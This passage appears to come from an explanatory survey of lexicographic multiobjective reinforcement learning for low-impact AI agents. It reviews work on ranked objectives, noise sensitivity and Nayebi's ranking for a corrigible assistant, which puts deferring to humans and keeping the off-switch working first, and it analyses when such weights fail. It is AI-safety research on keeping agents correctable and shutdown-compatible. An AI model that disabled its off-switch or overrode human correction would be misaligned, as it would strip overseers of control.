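A strict order of priorities makes sense when an outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every possible gain. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that no single score can represent this preference in an agent whose choices otherwise meet standard conditions of rationality. Representing it takes two numbers in a fixed order, first the probability of avoiding the outcome and then the expected utility if the agent avoids it.

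They illustrate this with an agent whose shortest route to a target crosses an unsafe area. A penalty on risk, or a limit that allows some risk, can lead the agent to cut through part of the area. The agent goes around if safety is ranked first or the risk limit is zero. They also prove that, with discounting, a ranked problem always has a best policy that works from every starting state and never needs to choose at random, a guarantee that problems with limits lack.

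But Shakerinava and colleagues also say that a strict order is appropriate only when people cannot trade one objective against another, which may be uncommon in practice. Impact and computing rarely meet that condition, since few designers would use a thousand servers to reduce impact by 0.001.

In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale, Dazeley and colleagues tested several priority rules on agents with a task reward and a separate impact measure. They calculated impact from the observed state of the environment, so nobody had to specify which side effects mattered. They compared these agents with an ordinary learning agent and scored all of them on a measure of the desired behavior that the agents couldn't observe.

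Smith and colleagues later reused four of the grid worlds. One offers a choice much like that between the careful and quick plans. An agent can reach its goal in six moves by leaving a door open, in eight by closing the door behind it, or in ten by walking around. The agent loses 10 points for leaving the door open, so the eight-move route is best.

Vamplew and colleagues found that priority rules interact badly with noisy estimates of future reward, a problem researchers hadn't reported before. Suppose the server agent must reject any plan with an estimated impact above 0.3, and its estimate for the careful plan has a typical error of 0.1 around the true value of 0.2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the agent rejects the careful plan about 16% of the time. It then does nothing, because the quick plan is also over the limit. With a weighted impact penalty and no limit, only an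 error of more than 0.3 would change the agent's choice, and errors that large occur about 0.1% of the time.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) cites evidence that priority rules with thresholds are particularly sensitive to noise. The paper predicts that neural networks will make this problem worse because they add approximation errors.

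Better algorithms may help. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the few earlier methods for tasks with ranked objectives were heuristics without guarantees, and that agents trained with them sometimes failed to reach the goal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed a family of algorithms for strictly ranked objectives in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* and proved that they converge to policies that respect the ranking.

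### A ranking that includes low impact

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact among five goals for an AI assistant. The aim is a *corrigible* assistant, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The goals are, in order:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Have a low impact, measured by a version of AUP for agents that can't observe everything.
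5. Do the task.

The ranking has no resource term. Nayebi also doesn't compare the goals one at a time but adds their scores, with weights far enough apart that a lower goal can't override a higher one. For low impact to override the task, the weights must satisfy

$$\alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c|}\,\alpha_5$$

where α₄ and α₅ are the weights on low impact and the task, B is the largest size the task's utility can have, and |c| is the smallest impact above zero that the measure can register. If B = 1 and |c| = 0.01, the weight on impact must be more than 200 times the weight on the task. If impact could be arbitrarily small, no weight would be large enough.

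Nayebi proves that these weights work in a one-round game in which the assistant can act, shut itself down or wait for human approval. Every optimal assistant waits, tells the truth, incurs no impact penalty and pursues the task only within those limits. The proof relies on the assistant having an option with no impact penalty, but the server agent can't do its job without incurring one. With an impact weight of 201, even the careful plan would lose about 40 points to earn 1, so the agent would do nothing. A designer who wants the videos converted has to rank impact below completing the task or ignore impacts under some threshold.

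Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the probability of failure when the assistant has learned its scores imperfectly. Larger weights increase the assistant's safety margins, but they also magnify errors in the scores. It follows from the published bound that an error of δ in the impact score makes the bound greater than 4δ/|c|, however large the weights are. With |c| = 0.01, an error of just 0.0025 pushes the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing. (Nayebi doesn't derive this figure.)

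The guarantee for several rounds has stricter conditions, because an action that looks worse now might lead to better scores later. Nayebi shows that increasing the weights can't meet these conditions if the discount factor is 0.5 or higher, and suggests also limiting the size of the rewards. For the impact term with |c| = 0.01, larger weights are enough only if the discount factor is below about 0.005. The server agent's discount factor is 0.9, so larger weights aren't enough for it.
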